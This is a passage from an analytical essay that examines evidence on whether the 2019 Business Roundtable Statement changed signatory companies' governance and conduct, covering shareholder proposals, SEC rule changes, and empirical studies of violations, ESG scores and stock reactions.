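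JPMorgan Chase and Johnson & Johnson, whose leaders had done the most to produce the Statement, had not updated their guidelines by the end of the study either. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase chaired the Roundtable in 2019, and Alex Gorsky of Johnson & Johnson chaired its governance committee. A year after the announcement, American Compass' *Recommended Reading* noted that the latest "Principles of Corporate Governance" on the Roundtable's own website still dated from 2016.

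### Bylaws, annual reports to shareholders, and directors' pay

The researchers also searched all 128 companies' bylaws, the binding rules for how a company is run. AECOM's bylaws alone mentioned shareholders 378 times. Only Procter & Gamble's directed leaders to consider a stakeholder group's interests, by declaring that the company's interests and its employees' were inseparable. This is weaker evidence of companies' priorities than it seems, because bylaws mostly cover meetings, votes and officers' powers, and would mention shareholders constantly even at a company that cared deeply about its workers.

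Still, boards could have added a stakeholder provision to their bylaws, and in October 2019 a corporate lawyer, Neil Whoriskey, drafted one. It would have required directors to consider customers, suppliers and communities as far as this served long-term shareholder value. Whoriskey thought that in practice it would let directors give those groups some weight of their own, because courts rarely second-guess a board's business judgment. The bylaw would have suited a board looking for legal cover, but none of the 128 companies adopted one like it.

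Companies send shareholders proxy statements before the annual meeting, and many use them to advertise their good governance. In the year after the signing, 109 of the 128 companies never mentioned the Statement in theirs, except where a shareholder proposal forced them to. Ten of the other 19 added that they had long followed its principles. None described signing as a step toward doing anything differently. The silence is striking if executives signed for the publicity, since a mention would have been free. Perhaps the publicity was meant for customers, employees and politicians, who don't read proxy statements.

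Directors' pay also remained tied to shareholders' interests. The guidelines of 70 companies called for directors to own shares or receive pay that tied their interests to shareholders', and no company's guidelines called for pay that tied them to stakeholders' interests. At the 52 companies for which the study gives detailed figures, shares made up a little over 60 percent of directors' pay on average. No director's pay depended on how employees, customers or other stakeholders had fared. The study didn't examine executives' pay, which is much more often tied to targets for safety, diversity or emissions.

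### What companies told shareholders who took them at their word

Ropes & Gray had been right about shareholder proposals. For the 2020 and 2021 annual meetings, shareholders submitted 42 proposals about carrying out the Statement to 26 of the signatories. Some shareholders asked only for a report on whether the company's governance should change, while others asked for changes that would have given the promise some force. Shareholders at Amazon, FedEx and Stryker proposed putting ordinary employees on the board, and those at Marathon Petroleum and Marriott proposed including stakeholder targets in executives' pay. Shareholders also asked several companies to become public benefit corporations, a legal form in which Delaware requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people.

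The companies opposed every proposal. Fifteen asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to agree that they could leave proposals off the ballot. Proposals reached a vote 27 times, and each time the board recommended voting against them.

In the process, 17 of the 26 companies said they already followed the Statement's principles and had no need to change. Apple told the SEC that Tim Cook's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". JPMorgan supplied a four-page chart to show that its earlier documents contained the same ideas. It later argued that directors of an ordinary company may consider stakeholders' interests when these don't conflict with shareholders', and cited the Statement as an example of this.

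These replies are the study's strongest evidence because the companies were explaining what they had meant, but the companies were also trying to win an argument. SEC rules let a company exclude a shareholder proposal it has already substantially carried out, so its lawyers had good reason to claim that nothing remained to be done. A company might also have planned improvements but not wanted a shareholder to dictate them. These motives do not explain as easily why so many companies opposed measures that would have given employees or other stakeholders some power of their own.

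Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the Statement was mostly for show. Their documents are strong evidence against the commitment hypothesis, but weaker evidence that the executives were after good publicity. The executives may instead have sincerely believed that their companies already treated everyone well, in which case they would have had no reason to rewrite anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita offered this as a possible reason for the missing board votes.

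Documents are also a limited guide to behavior. The Business Roundtable made this point in 1997, observing that people study the formal side of governance partly because they can tabulate it. A company might raise or cut wages whether or not it amends its guidelines. Other researchers have compared signatories' legal violations and ESG scores with those of similar companies.

Most signatories left in place a written standard under which directors answer to shareholders, and kept paying directors mainly in shares. This supports the claim that the pledge changed little, but critics of the Statement tend to overlook that it also counts somewhat against the claim that signing was a way to escape judgment. If chief executives had wanted formal protection from shareholders, they would have gained most from new guidelines that told directors to balance several interests, because a chief executive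 with poor results could then have cited the company's own rules in defense. The executives could still use the Statement in speeches and letters, where it might help them with investors who never read the guidelines.

### The Roundtable's several accounts of what it had done

The Roundtable denies that it abandoned shareholders. In its August 2019 answers, it stressed that companies must consider stakeholders to succeed and "return value to shareholders". In response to the charge of entrenchment, it said it did not support radical changes to corporate governance and expected shareholders to keep holding companies accountable for long-term returns. In Fortune's *Business Roundtable CEO* (2021), its president, Joshua Bolten, told podcast hosts that a company won't flourish in the long run unless it takes care of its customers, employees, suppliers and communities. He thought the hardest part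 was working out how to measure what corporate leaders were doing.

In its 2024 essay, the Roundtable said that the 1997 text could be misinterpreted and did not reflect how chief executives hoped to run their companies. It said the 2019 Statement asked companies to look after the people who contribute directly to their success, not to solve every social problem.

This position is coherent and fits what the companies told the SEC, but it doesn't fit the Roundtable's own publicity. A press release announcing a move away from shareholder primacy suggests that shareholders will sometimes come second. Bolten encouraged that reading a year later in the *Wall Street Journal*, where he wrote that the executives had "overturned" the policy of maximizing shareholder returns. As Bebchuk and Tallarita report, he also argued there that a commitment to stakeholders called for opposing hedge fund activists,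 the investors most likely to demand a new chief executive.

The Roundtable has thus described the same five commitments both as a break with the past and as a clearer description of existing practice. It may not have planned this, since an association of nearly 200 chief executives probably includes people who believed each version. But the ambiguity is useful to a manager, as a choice of performance measures would be. She can cite the first version to a critic who wants more for workers and the second to a shareholder who asks whether profits still come first.

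The 2024 essay cites what members have done for stakeholders as evidence of progress. PepsiCo has given more than 26,000 employees access to free courses since 2022, and in 2021 Walmart began a plan to spend $350 billion on products made, grown or assembled in the United States. Some of these large programs surely help people, but the essay doesn't compare the signatories with other companies or with their own earlier conduct. It describes Cisco's training academy as one of the longest-running programs of its kind, so the Statement can't have inspired it. The claim that more than 7 million Americans entered the middle class through jobs at leading companies covers 2018 to 2022, which starts before anyone signed.

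### The attack from the other side

A group of state treasurers reached the opposite conclusion from Bebchuk and Tallarita, complaining that the Statement had changed companies far too much. In a letter to Bolten published as the State Financial Officers Foundation's *Five Years of Failure following Redefinition of The Purpose of Corporation* (2024), they blamed it for racial hiring targets, executive bonuses tied to diversity, and banks' promises to steer lending toward net-zero emissions. They also cited JPMorgan's promise to spend an extra $750 million with Black, Hispanic and Latino-owned suppliers, which the bank met two years early. The treasurers wanted the Roundtable to withdraw the Statement and return to shareholder primacy.

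According to their letter, more than three quarters of S&P 500 companies tied some executive pay to diversity goals in 2023, a fact the document study missed. A researcher who looks only at what directors earn will conclude that stakeholder measures play no part in pay.

But the same figure weakens the treasurers' case against the Statement. Three quarters of the S&P 500 is about 375 companies, nearly three times the number of public signatories in Bebchuk and Tallarita's study. Most companies with such bonuses therefore never signed. Investors, employees and the protests of 2020 put pressure on companies whether or not their chief executives belonged to the Roundtable. To blame the Statement, the treasurers would have to show that signatories changed more than other companies.

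The treasurers also cite the survey of 48 companies. They take the missing board votes as a sign that executives committed other people's money on their own authority, whereas Bebchuk and Tallarita took them as a sign that the executives had promised nothing important. The missing votes are consistent with both readings, but the companies' later statements to the SEC favor Bebchuk and Tallarita's.

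The treasurers come closest to alleging entrenchment in their argument about who decides. Stakeholders disagree with one another, so managers who promise to serve them all have to choose which to favor, and the treasurers predict that they will favor the groups with the most political power. This resembles Cespa and Cestone's account of managers who make concessions to activists. The treasurers offer no evidence that any executive kept her job that way.

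### Shareholders' power to challenge managers

When the Council of Institutional Investors accused the Roundtable of working to reduce shareholders' rights, it was referring to a long record. In 2010 the SEC adopted a "proxy access" rule, which would have let investors who had held at least 3 percent of a company's shares for three years put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. Without the rule, a challenger usually had to pay for a separate campaign with its own ballot. The Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in July 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects.

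Opponents of the rule in that case argued that union and government pension funds might use it to pursue goals such as protecting jobs instead of raising the value of the shares. The court faulted the SEC for failing to deal with this objection. The Roundtable was in court to defeat a rule that critics disliked partly because it might help employees, eight years before promising to deliver value to them.

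By August 2019 the Business Roundtable was campaigning to make shareholder proposals harder to submit. Activistmonitor reported that the group was pressing the SEC to raise both the number of shares a proposer must own and the percentage of the vote a proposal must win before anyone can submit it again. Andrew Behar of As You Sow, a nonprofit that promotes corporate responsibility, noticed that the Roundtable was trying to stop shareholders from raising ideas it had itself adopted. He and Bryan McGannon of US SIF, an association for sustainable investing, thought the group would be more believable if it dropped the campaign.

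It did not, and in September 2020 the SEC tightened the rules:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum holding for an investor who has owned shares for one year | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| For two years | $2,000 | $15,000 |
| For three years | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Support needed to resubmit after a first vote | 3% | 5% |
| After a second vote | 6% | 15% |
| After a third or later vote | 10% | 25% |

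Under the old rules, a proposal that won 20 percent of the vote on its third attempt could come back the next year, but the new rules let the company keep it off the ballot for a few years. Proposals on social questions were most at risk of being excluded because they often start with little support and gain it slowly.

In 2023 the Roundtable also filed an appeal in a case over the SEC's rules for proxy advisory firms, which advise large investors on how to vote. The SEC's staff then moved closer to the Roundtable's position. In February 2025 it made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on social issues that have little to do with their own business. In November 2025 it announced that, for the season running to September 2026, it would stop giving its view on most requests to exclude proposals, though companies still had to notify the SEC. JPMorgan and Apple had to persuade the staff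 that they already followed the Statement, but a company making that argument in 2026 could usually exclude the proposal on its own judgment, unless the shareholder sued.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to consider revising or repealing its rules on proxy advisers and shareholder proposals. The Business Roundtable welcomed the executive order the next day.

### A wish for insulation or a dislike of costly proposals?

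The Roundtable's campaigns could have an innocent explanation. Under the old rules, anyone with $2,000 of shares could force a company to spend money on lawyers and make every other shareholder consider a proposal that hardly anyone supported. An executive could think this wasteful and still want shareholders to fire her if she did badly. Most proposals aren't binding, and those about lobbying or emissions don't threaten anyone's job.

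The 2020 rules fit this explanation fairly well. A proposal with a real chance of winning can easily clear a 25 percent threshold, so the resubmission limits mainly affect proposals that most shareholders reject. The higher ownership requirements are more troubling, because small shareholders submit many of the proposals to remove takeover defenses, like those in the close votes that Cheng and colleagues studied. But a small shareholder could still submit one after holding $2,000 of shares for three years.

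The proxy access suit is harder to explain by cost. At a company worth $10 billion, 3 percent of the shares is $300 million, and an investor who has held that much for three years is neither frivolous nor in a hurry. The rule concerned the election of directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. The Roundtable could have asked for stricter conditions, and its legal case did turn on costs that the SEC had failed to count. Even so, this was a rule that would have made managers easier to replace, and the association that speaks for them fought it and won. (The victory mattered less than it seemed. Most large companies later adopted some form of proxy access, often because shareholder proposals asked for it, and investors have almost never used it.)

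The SEC's decision to stop reviewing most requests also does more than reduce costs, since it lets a company leave out a popular proposal about as easily as an unpopular one. The Roundtable welcomed the later executive order, which suggests that the limits won in 2020 had not satisfied the group, though it doesn't show that the group wanted this particular change.

These campaigns began while the Roundtable was officially committed to shareholder primacy and continued after it announced a move away from that position. In 2011 opponents of proxy access warned that shareholders might care too much about jobs. In 2020 Bolten invoked stakeholders against hedge funds. The two arguments conflict, but each would leave managers facing less pressure from investors. One would expect this pattern from executives who want insulation from that pressure and use whichever argument is available.

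The Roundtable's support for the 2020 limits on shareholders is weaker evidence about why chief executives signed the Statement. The Roundtable won its greatest victory over shareholder power eight years before the Statement without relying on stakeholder language, and it would probably have sought the 2020 limits anyway. The Council of Institutional Investors' other complaint is more telling, because it concerns something the Roundtable could have done but did not. If chief executives had wanted to answer to more people, they could have supported a new power for employees or communities to match those they wanted to take from shareholders. Shareholders at Amazon, FedEx and Stryker proposed one such power, a board seat for ordinary employees, and all three companies opposed it.

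## How the signing companies behaved before and after 2019

Researchers have compared the signatories with other companies on legal violations, emissions, ratings, share prices, payouts and pay. One study found that signatories broke federal rules more often than their peers before the Statement and did not close the gap afterwards. Another found that they had better ESG scores. Both may well be correct, because a company can have excellent written safety policies and still break safety rules.

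### Finding peers for very large companies

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 of the 181 original signatories with 3,961 other listed companies. It leaves out 28 signatories that were private or belonged to foreign companies, and another 12 that lacked data for 2018 or 2020, often because another company had bought them.

Signatories are among the largest companies in their industries, so comparing them directly with other companies would reveal little. The researchers therefore used entropy balancing, a method that gives each comparison company a weight so that the weighted group resembles the signatories. Suppose the average signatory is worth $60 billion, and the comparison group has 900 companies worth $5 billion each and 100 worth $80 billion each. The group's unweighted average is $12.5 billion, but it rises to about $60 billion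 if each large company counts about 25 times as much as each small one. Many sets of weights could match the signatories on several characteristics at once, and the method selects the set closest to equal weights.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched the average and the spread of a dozen characteristics, including market value, profitability, debt, sales growth and the share of sales made abroad. They set the weights using 2018 data and used the same weights for 2020. They also allowed for differences between industries.

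The method can only balance what the researchers measured. Also, few non-signatories resemble signatories like Walmart or Apple, so those that come closest have a lot of influence on the result.

### More violations, and no clear improvement

The study's record of misconduct comes from Violation Tracker, a database run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. The database covers penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. Most of the penalties concern workplace safety, and others concern underpaid workers, illegal resistance to unions, pollution and unsafe products.

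| Type of violation | Signatories' excess over peers in 2018 | Change in that excess by 2020 | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any federal rule | 21.2 points | −3.4 points | −16 to +9 |
| Labor | 14.3 points | −2.7 points | −17 to +11 |
| Environmental | 10.8 points | +1.9 points | −6 to +10 |

The figures are percentage-point differences in the chance that a company had at least one violation during the year. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the study's estimates and their margins of error. About 54 percent of companies in the balanced sample had a violation in a given year, so a gap of this size means that roughly 64 percent of signatories and 45 percent of their peers had one.

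Raghunandan and Rajgopal conclude that signatories did not live up to their stated commitments before 2019 and did not improve afterwards. The evidence for the period before 2019 is much stronger. None of the changes after 2019 is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that nothing improved. The labor gap, for example, might have closed completely or nearly doubled.

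They repeated the comparison with two years on each side, 2017–2018 and 2020–2021, to reduce the effect of any single odd year. The 2017–2018 gaps for labor and environmental violations were larger than in the first comparison, at 22.9 and 16.0 points, and again did not change significantly after the statement.

Most of the penalties were small. The median fine from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety, was under $10,000. A small fine can still follow serious harm, because the law sets the amounts and doesn't let OSHA raise a fine when a violation kills someone. But when the researchers looked separately at more serious cases, they found that signatories were not significantly more or less likely than their peers to pay large settlements over wages or discrimination, settle securities lawsuits, or face sanctions from the SEC.

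Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories with a recent change of chief executive had much the same earlier record as those without one. This does not support the idea that new chief executives signed to make up for their predecessors' misconduct. Signatories' profit margins and share returns were no better than their peers', so shareholders do not seem to have profited at stakeholders' expense either.

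### Companies that signed later

Another 59 companies had signed by November 2022. They could see that signing had done the first group very little harm. The researchers argue that the original signatories took more of a risk, so they must have had stronger reasons to sign. One possible reason is that they had more to distract people from.

The study reports no difference between late signatories and their peers and presents this as support for the argument, but only 40 late signatories had usable data. They were an estimated 12.7 points more likely than their peers to have a labor violation, against 15.4 points for the original group in the same comparison. The two estimates are close, and only the second is statistically significant because the original group is more than three times as large. The environmental estimates differ more, at 2.5 points for the late group and 11.2 for the original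 group, but the late group is too small for that difference to support a theory about why the first group signed.

### Emissions, subsidies and lobbying

In 2018 the signatories' operations and the energy they bought also produced about 50 percent more greenhouse gas than those of comparable companies. Signatories emitted more per dollar of revenue too. Emissions from the rest of their supply chains and from customers using their products did not differ significantly.

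Emissions are the one measure of conduct on which signatories clearly improved. Their total emissions fell 12 to 18 percent relative to their peers' after the Statement, depending on the version of the test. Raghunandan and Rajgopal discount this because emissions per dollar of revenue did not fall in the same way, which suggests to them that signatories cut production rather than making it cleaner.

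That may be right, but the test was poorly suited to showing it. Average emissions per dollar in the sample were about nine times the median, so a few heavy polluters, such as power companies, dominate the average. A 15 percent cut in a typical company's emissions per dollar would be far too small for the test to detect. Lower production also reduces total emissions, provided that no other company makes up the difference. The fall in emissions is still weak evidence that the Statement worked, since many large companies had made climate plans before 2019.

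In 2018, signatories were about 20 percentage points more likely than their peers to receive a company-specific government subsidy or tax break. Raghunandan and Rajgopal count this against them, arguing that a responsible company pays for its own facilities. But a town that offers a tax break to attract a factory might not think the company irresponsible for accepting it. The subsidy data after 2018 were too incomplete to show whether anything changed.

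Signatories also lobbied more than other companies, but the study's claim that they spent 4.4 times as much is a mistake. Their average was 4.4 units higher on the logarithm of lobbying spending plus one dollar, which is not a ratio of spending. On this scale, going from no lobbying to the sample's median of $770,000 a year adds about 13.6 units. A gap of 4.4 would appear if the share of companies that lobby were 32 percentage points higher among signatories, even if every company that lobbied spent that median amount. The researchers report a much smaller difference among companies that lobby. The overall difference between signatories and other companies did not change after the Statement.

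The signing companies lobby more, which is unsurprising because their chief executives belong to a lobbying association. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that the companies may have signed to divert regulators' attention from their records, but acknowledge that they can't test this.

### How much of the gap is size?

A large company has more chances to break a rule than a small one. Suppose two companies are equally careful, but each of their workplaces still has a 1 percent chance of a penalty in any year. The company with 60 workplaces has a 45 percent chance of at least one penalty, and the company with 100 has a 63 percent chance. The difference between those figures is very close to the gap between signatories and their peers.

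Entropy balancing reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because the researchers matched companies by market value, and two companies worth $100 billion may have very different numbers of warehouses. They also allowed for the number of employees relative to sales, and they report similar results when matching by total assets or employees instead. That makes it less likely that size explains the whole gap. But they didn't count workplaces, and some employees work abroad, where federal inspectors don't go. Penalties per thousand American workers would be a fairer measure than whether a company had any penalty.

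The pandemic is a better explanation for the lack of improvement than company size, because signatories were about as large in 2020 as in 2018. Inspectors visited fewer workplaces in 2020, so they had less chance to record progress or decline. Some signatories closed their sites for months, while others hired thousands of people in a hurry. Including 2021 helps, but a company that began to improve in late 2019 would still have had little more than two years to show it.

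Comparing signatories with their peers also can't reveal improvements common to both groups. If investors and employees pushed all large companies to become safer, signatories could have become safer without improving relative to their peers. This limits what the comparison can show about workers' lives, but not about the Statement, because a pledge deserves little credit for improvements that also happened at companies that never made it.

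### The signature as a costly signal

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, make the main case that signing meant something. They agree with Bebchuk and Tallarita that the Statement doesn't reject shareholder primacy. But they argue that by signing it, a chief executive shows investors she believes that she has a moral duty to stakeholders and that treating them well makes shareholders richer in the long run. Many business decisions involve options that look equally profitable in advance but affect workers differently, so an investor may want to know which she would tend to choose.

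Investors can learn something from a signature only if insincere executives are less willing to give it. Suppose the good publicity from signing is worth $1 million to a chief executive, and public exposure as a hypocrite would cost her $5 million. An executive who believes in the Statement thinks there is a 10 percent chance she will do something that exposes her, so she expects to lose $500,000 and signs. One who doesn't believe in it puts the chance at 50 percent, so she expects to lose $2.5 million and doesn't sign.

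But if exposure costs only $1.5 million, the expected losses are $150,000 and $750,000. Both executives sign, so the list of signers doesn't help readers tell them apart. Whether the Statement is cheap talk depends on how likely exposure is and how much it costs.

Dammann and Lawrence point out that newspapers criticized signatories that laid people off during the pandemic. They also argue that signing attracts shareholders who care about stakeholders, and that these shareholders may later oppose an executive who does not. Both risks seem plausible, but the study doesn't measure either. The Statement's vague wording keeps them low, since it is hard to prove that anyone has broken it. Companies with a public record of violations signed anyway, which suggests that their executives weren't very worried about exposure.

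### Better scores and more exits from Russia

To find out whether signatories did behave differently, Dammann and Lawrence used ESG scores from the data company Refinitiv for about 2,800 American companies. They allowed for each company's assets, debt, sales, employees and profitability, and measured how far signatories were ahead of the others:

| Score, out of 100 | Signatories' lead in 2019 | Signatories' lead in 2021 |
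|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Human rights | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| Communities | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Use of resources | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Responsibility for products | 3.8 (not significant) | 3.5 (not significant) |

Signatories also led on emissions policies and environmental innovation in both years. The Business Roundtable's list was a reasonable place to look for companies with high ESG scores.

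Company size is at least as serious a problem here as in the study of violations. Signatories led by 37.6 points on the workforce score before any adjustment, and by 12.6 points after adjustment for assets, debt and industry, so those characteristics accounted for about two thirds of the original lead. Dammann and Lawrence adjusted for size with a formula that assumes scores rise steadily with the logarithm of a company's assets, rather than by reweighting their comparison group. If the very largest companies depart from that pattern, some of the remaining lead is also due to size.

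They also report that signing predicted improvement in the workforce and community scores, though the table shows signatories' lead shrinking in both. The two findings differ because the first compares companies that had the same score in 2019. This is reasonable because a company that already scores 90 has little room to rise, but it can make one group seem to improve when neither has changed.

Suppose signatories average 75 and other companies average 45 every year, while individual companies move above and below their group's average. If a signatory and a non-signatory both scored 60 in 2019, the signatory was having a bad year for its group and the non-signatory a good one. If each then moves halfway back to its group's average, the signatory rises to 67.5 and the non-signatory falls to 52.5. The resulting 15-point gap looks like a large improvement by the signatory, although neither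 group's average has changed.

Dammann and Lawrence's adjustments for size make the two groups more alike, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. They also measured improvement in percentage terms, so a company that rose from 5 to 10 counts as much as one that rose from 45 to 90. The community result held up in all their further checks, but they warn that the workforce result was not very robust. They found no significant improvement in any other category.

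Raghunandan and Rajgopal also looked at Refinitiv's scores. Signatories led their reweighted peers by about 11 points before the Statement, and the lead shrank by more than half afterwards. Both studies therefore suggest that signatories did not pull further ahead in the ratings.

Dammann and Lawrence's other test was whether signatories were more likely to end their Russian business by the end of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. They tested this because the Statement refers to dignity and ethical dealing. Signing raised the probability by just under 2 percentage points. This effect is larger than it seems, because most of the roughly 4,000 companies in the sample never left Russia, many presumably because they had no business there.

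That also makes the comparison hard to interpret, since a large multinational is more likely to have something to withdraw. Dammann and Lawrence therefore repeated the test using only companies on the Yale School of Management's list of business responses to the invasion. Signatories were still more likely to have withdrawn completely, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers also counted companies that suspended or reduced their operations. With another statistical method, the estimated effect of signing ranged from 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on which other factors they included. The result is some evidence of a real difference, but the estimate of its size is unreliable. Leaving Russia was also popular in the United States, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than an unpopular or expensive decision would be.

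### What fines and ratings leave out

ESG scores may reward companies for what they publish about their good conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found in earlier research that scores correlated with how much a company chose to disclose and had no clear relation to its legal record or emissions. A large company with a sustainability department can publish a human rights policy, a diversity report and a list of training programs, each of which may raise its score regardless of its actual working conditions.

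Dammann and Lawrence reply that Refinitiv tries to measure activity rather than count words, and that their adjustments for company size address the complaint that small companies can't afford to report as much. Their more basic answer is that their argument doesn't depend on the quality of the ratings, because some investors care about ESG scores and a signature that predicts high scores is useful to those investors.

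This answer defends the study's conclusion by greatly narrowing it. Workers have no reason to care whether a signature predicts a rating unless the rating reflects how their employer treats them. Investors may not gain much either, since they can look up this year's score without consulting the Statement. A signature would be more useful to them if it predicted how scores will change, but the evidence is weakest on that point.

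Violation records are also an incomplete measure. Most of what the Statement promised employees goes well beyond what the law requires. If a retailer raised starting pay by $3 an hour and paid for its cashiers' degrees, its record in Violation Tracker would not change. The database also depends on inspectors. A company with unions that report every hazard may receive more penalties than a more dangerous one where workers are afraid to complain.

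A company could therefore top the ratings for workforce policy and still have more safety violations than its peers. High ratings and violations may even tend to go together, because large, prominent companies publish more and also attract more inspectors. In judging the charge that signatories' words don't match their actions, the violation records deserve more weight, despite their gaps. A penalty records something a company did, while a policy is another promise, like the Statement itself.

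Wages, injuries per hour worked and staff turnover would be better evidence than either, but companies don't have to publish most of these figures in a comparable form. Emissions come closest to the ideal measure, because they are physical quantities and most of the companies that mattered in the comparison disclosed their own. The emissions results were mixed.

### How the stock market reacted

Investors had a strong financial reason to work out what the Statement meant. If they thought it was empty, signatories' share prices should not have moved. If they thought it would let managers neglect shareholders, prices should have fallen. A sincere commitment could have moved prices either way, depending on whether investors thought treating stakeholders well was profitable.

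In *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, Glambosky, Jory and Ngo studied 163 listed signatories and found that their shares gained 0.24 to 0.40 percentage points more than expected in the days around the announcement. The companies were worth $13.7 trillion in total, so the extra gain came to $33 billion to $55 billion. The researchers call the result a vindication of stakeholder theory, the view that companies do better by looking after everyone they affect.

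Dammann and Lawrence found an even larger gain, of 0.5 to 0.7 percent over two days, but they don't trust it. All the companies signed on the same day, and the share prices of large American companies tend to move together. If investors happened to favor big, stable businesses on August 19, 2019, most signatories' shares would have risen regardless of the Statement. Treating the companies as more than 100 independent observations would then make a coincidence look like strong evidence.

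They checked this in two ways. When they compared one portfolio of signatories with another of the remaining companies, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also repeated the test as if the announcement had come on each of the other trading days of 2019. They found a significant gap at least as large as the one on the real date on 9 percent of those days, so the original gap is weak evidence about the pledge.

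Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant share-price reaction over two or five days, and no unusual trading. Signatories gained 2.4 percent over 19 trading days, but a period that long includes many other events. Marlo and Perry (2023), in *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition*, compared members of the Business Roundtable with other companies and found gains that began the week before the announcement. Either the news leaked or, as Dammann and Lawrence's checks suggest, large companies' shares did well that month in general.

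The market's reaction therefore doesn't show that stakeholder theory is right. It is slightly more useful as evidence about entrenchment, since none of these studies found the fall in share prices expected if investors had seen a serious threat to their control over managers. But investors may have thought that the Statement gave managers no protection they didn't already have. Two days of trading also can't show how executives would use the Statement years later, when they had bad results to explain.

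### Layoffs, payouts and pay in the pandemic

The pandemic arrived seven months after the Statement and forced many companies to choose between their workers and their shareholders. In May 2020 the *Washington Post* named three signatories that had furloughed workers while paying dividends. Tyler Wry of the Wharton School found that in the first weeks of the crisis, signatories were nearly 20 percent more likely than similar companies to announce layoffs or furloughs, and paid out more to shareholders. The consultancy KKS Advisors found in its *Test of Corporate Purpose* (2020) that signatories did no better than other large American and European companies in responding to the pandemic and to inequality.

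These early comparisons cover a period when nobody knew how long the shutdowns would last. A hotel chain with no guests had to furlough people whether or not its chief executive had signed the statement, and furloughed workers could at least expect to return. Still, a pledge to stakeholders ought to matter most in a crisis, and if it made companies treat workers better, one would expect these comparisons to show some sign of it.

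Payouts are the exception. Glambosky and colleagues found that in the quarters after the Statement, signatories reduced share buybacks (purchases of their own stock, which return money to shareholders) relative to other companies. They see this as evidence that signatories were moving money from shareholders to stakeholders. They may be right, and the finding doesn't necessarily contradict Wry, because a company can cut its buybacks and still pay out more than its peers.

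But a cut in buybacks doesn't show where the money went. A company that stops buying its own shares might raise wages, or it might keep the cash because it fears a recession. From mid-2020, regulators also restricted buybacks by the largest American banks, several of which had signed the statement. Evidence that stakeholders gained would have to come from wages, prices or payments to suppliers. Marlo and Perry looked for such gains among Business Roundtable members and found very little evidence of them.

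They also found that executives' pay rose significantly in the years after the Statement, as a critic would predict. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared each chief executive's pay with the norm for companies of similar size in the same industry, and found no significant difference between signatories and their peers, either before or after the Statement. Marlo and Perry report that member companies' shares outperformed those of other companies in the same years. Executives receive much of their pay in shares, so their pay may have risen because share prices did. The increase would then be an ordinary reward for serving shareholders, unrelated to the Statement.

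### Did entrenched managers sign more readily?

Dammann and Lawrence compared companies using an index of six arrangements that limit shareholders' power, such as poison pills and staggered boards. Companies were 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to sign the Statement for each additional arrangement they had. If executives had signed to protect themselves from shareholders, one might expect managers who already had weak supervision to be the most eager to sign. They therefore take the result as evidence against the view that the Statement was a cover for self-serving managers.

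The result may partly reflect size, because the largest companies have fewer of these arrangements and were the most likely to sign. Dammann and Lawrence controlled for each company's assets. But when Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared signatories with closely matched peers, they found no significant difference in the index or in the share of independent directors. After the Statement, signatories' scores on the index rose relative to their peers' by less than a tenth of one arrangement, which was not significant by the usual standard and is too small to matter.

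Even if companies with weak defenses were reliably more likely to sign, that would not rule out entrenchment as a motive. Cespa and Cestone's theory also implies that less entrenched managers should be the ones who sign, because they need allies more. Some critics expect the worst-supervised managers to sign and others expect the most exposed to sign, but both groups would interpret the result they predict as entrenchment.

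Raghunandan and Rajgopal found one difference in how signatories treated their shareholders. Managers at signatories were about 13 percentage points more likely to oppose a shareholder proposal that Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest proxy advisory firm, had recommended. This was equally true before and after the Statement. The difference fits the Business Roundtable's long campaign against shareholder proposals, although prominent companies also receive more of them and so have more occasions to disagree.

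The most important evidence would be whether chief executives who signed kept their jobs after poor results. Dammann and Lawrence collected some of the necessary data for another purpose. The list included 226 companies by the end of 2022, but at 86 of them the chief executive who signed had left or the company no longer existed. Signing therefore did not guarantee that an executive would stay in office. However, some of those who left retired on good terms, and the study didn't compare their departures with those at other companies or check how their companies had been performing.

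## Executives who cite stakeholders after missing earnings forecasts

Flugum and Souther (2023), in *Stakeholder Value*, used executives' quarterly explanations of company results to test whether executives bring up stakeholders when results disappoint, and whether boards then treat them more leniently. This is the most direct test of whether stakeholder language protects managers from removal.

### Why earnings announcements suit the question

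Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings before the company reports them. Anyone can then compare the reported earnings with the average forecast and see by how many cents per share the company missed, if it did. Executives care a great deal about reaching the average forecast, and they usually speak to analysts or the press right after the report. If an executive who has just missed it starts talking about a different goal, she is choosing the measure after seeing the result, as the manager with two yardsticks did.

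Comparing earnings with forecasts also helps rule out the innocent explanation that planned spending on stakeholders caused the miss. A company that raises wages will earn less for a while, but if it has announced the raise, analysts will have lowered their forecasts too, so the raise should not make the company miss them.

### What counted as stakeholder language

Flugum and Souther collected American companies' quarterly reports from 2015 to 2020 and searched for the word "stakeholder" in everything executives said publicly in the two weeks after each one. They counted a remark if it expressed a focus on stakeholders' value, benefit or interests, or used a close synonym. For example, they counted "Our purpose is to create value for our stakeholders", from Cogent Communications, but not remarks thanking stakeholders for a great quarter.

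In 2015, executives cited stakeholders after fewer than 0.15 percent of reports. The share had reached about 7 percent just before the Business Roundtable's Statement and rose to nearly 12 percent just after. About two thirds of the remarks came from earnings calls, and 91 percent of those were in the executives' own presentation rather than in answers to questions. Most of these executives had presumably planned to mention stakeholders and were not dodging an analyst's awkward question.

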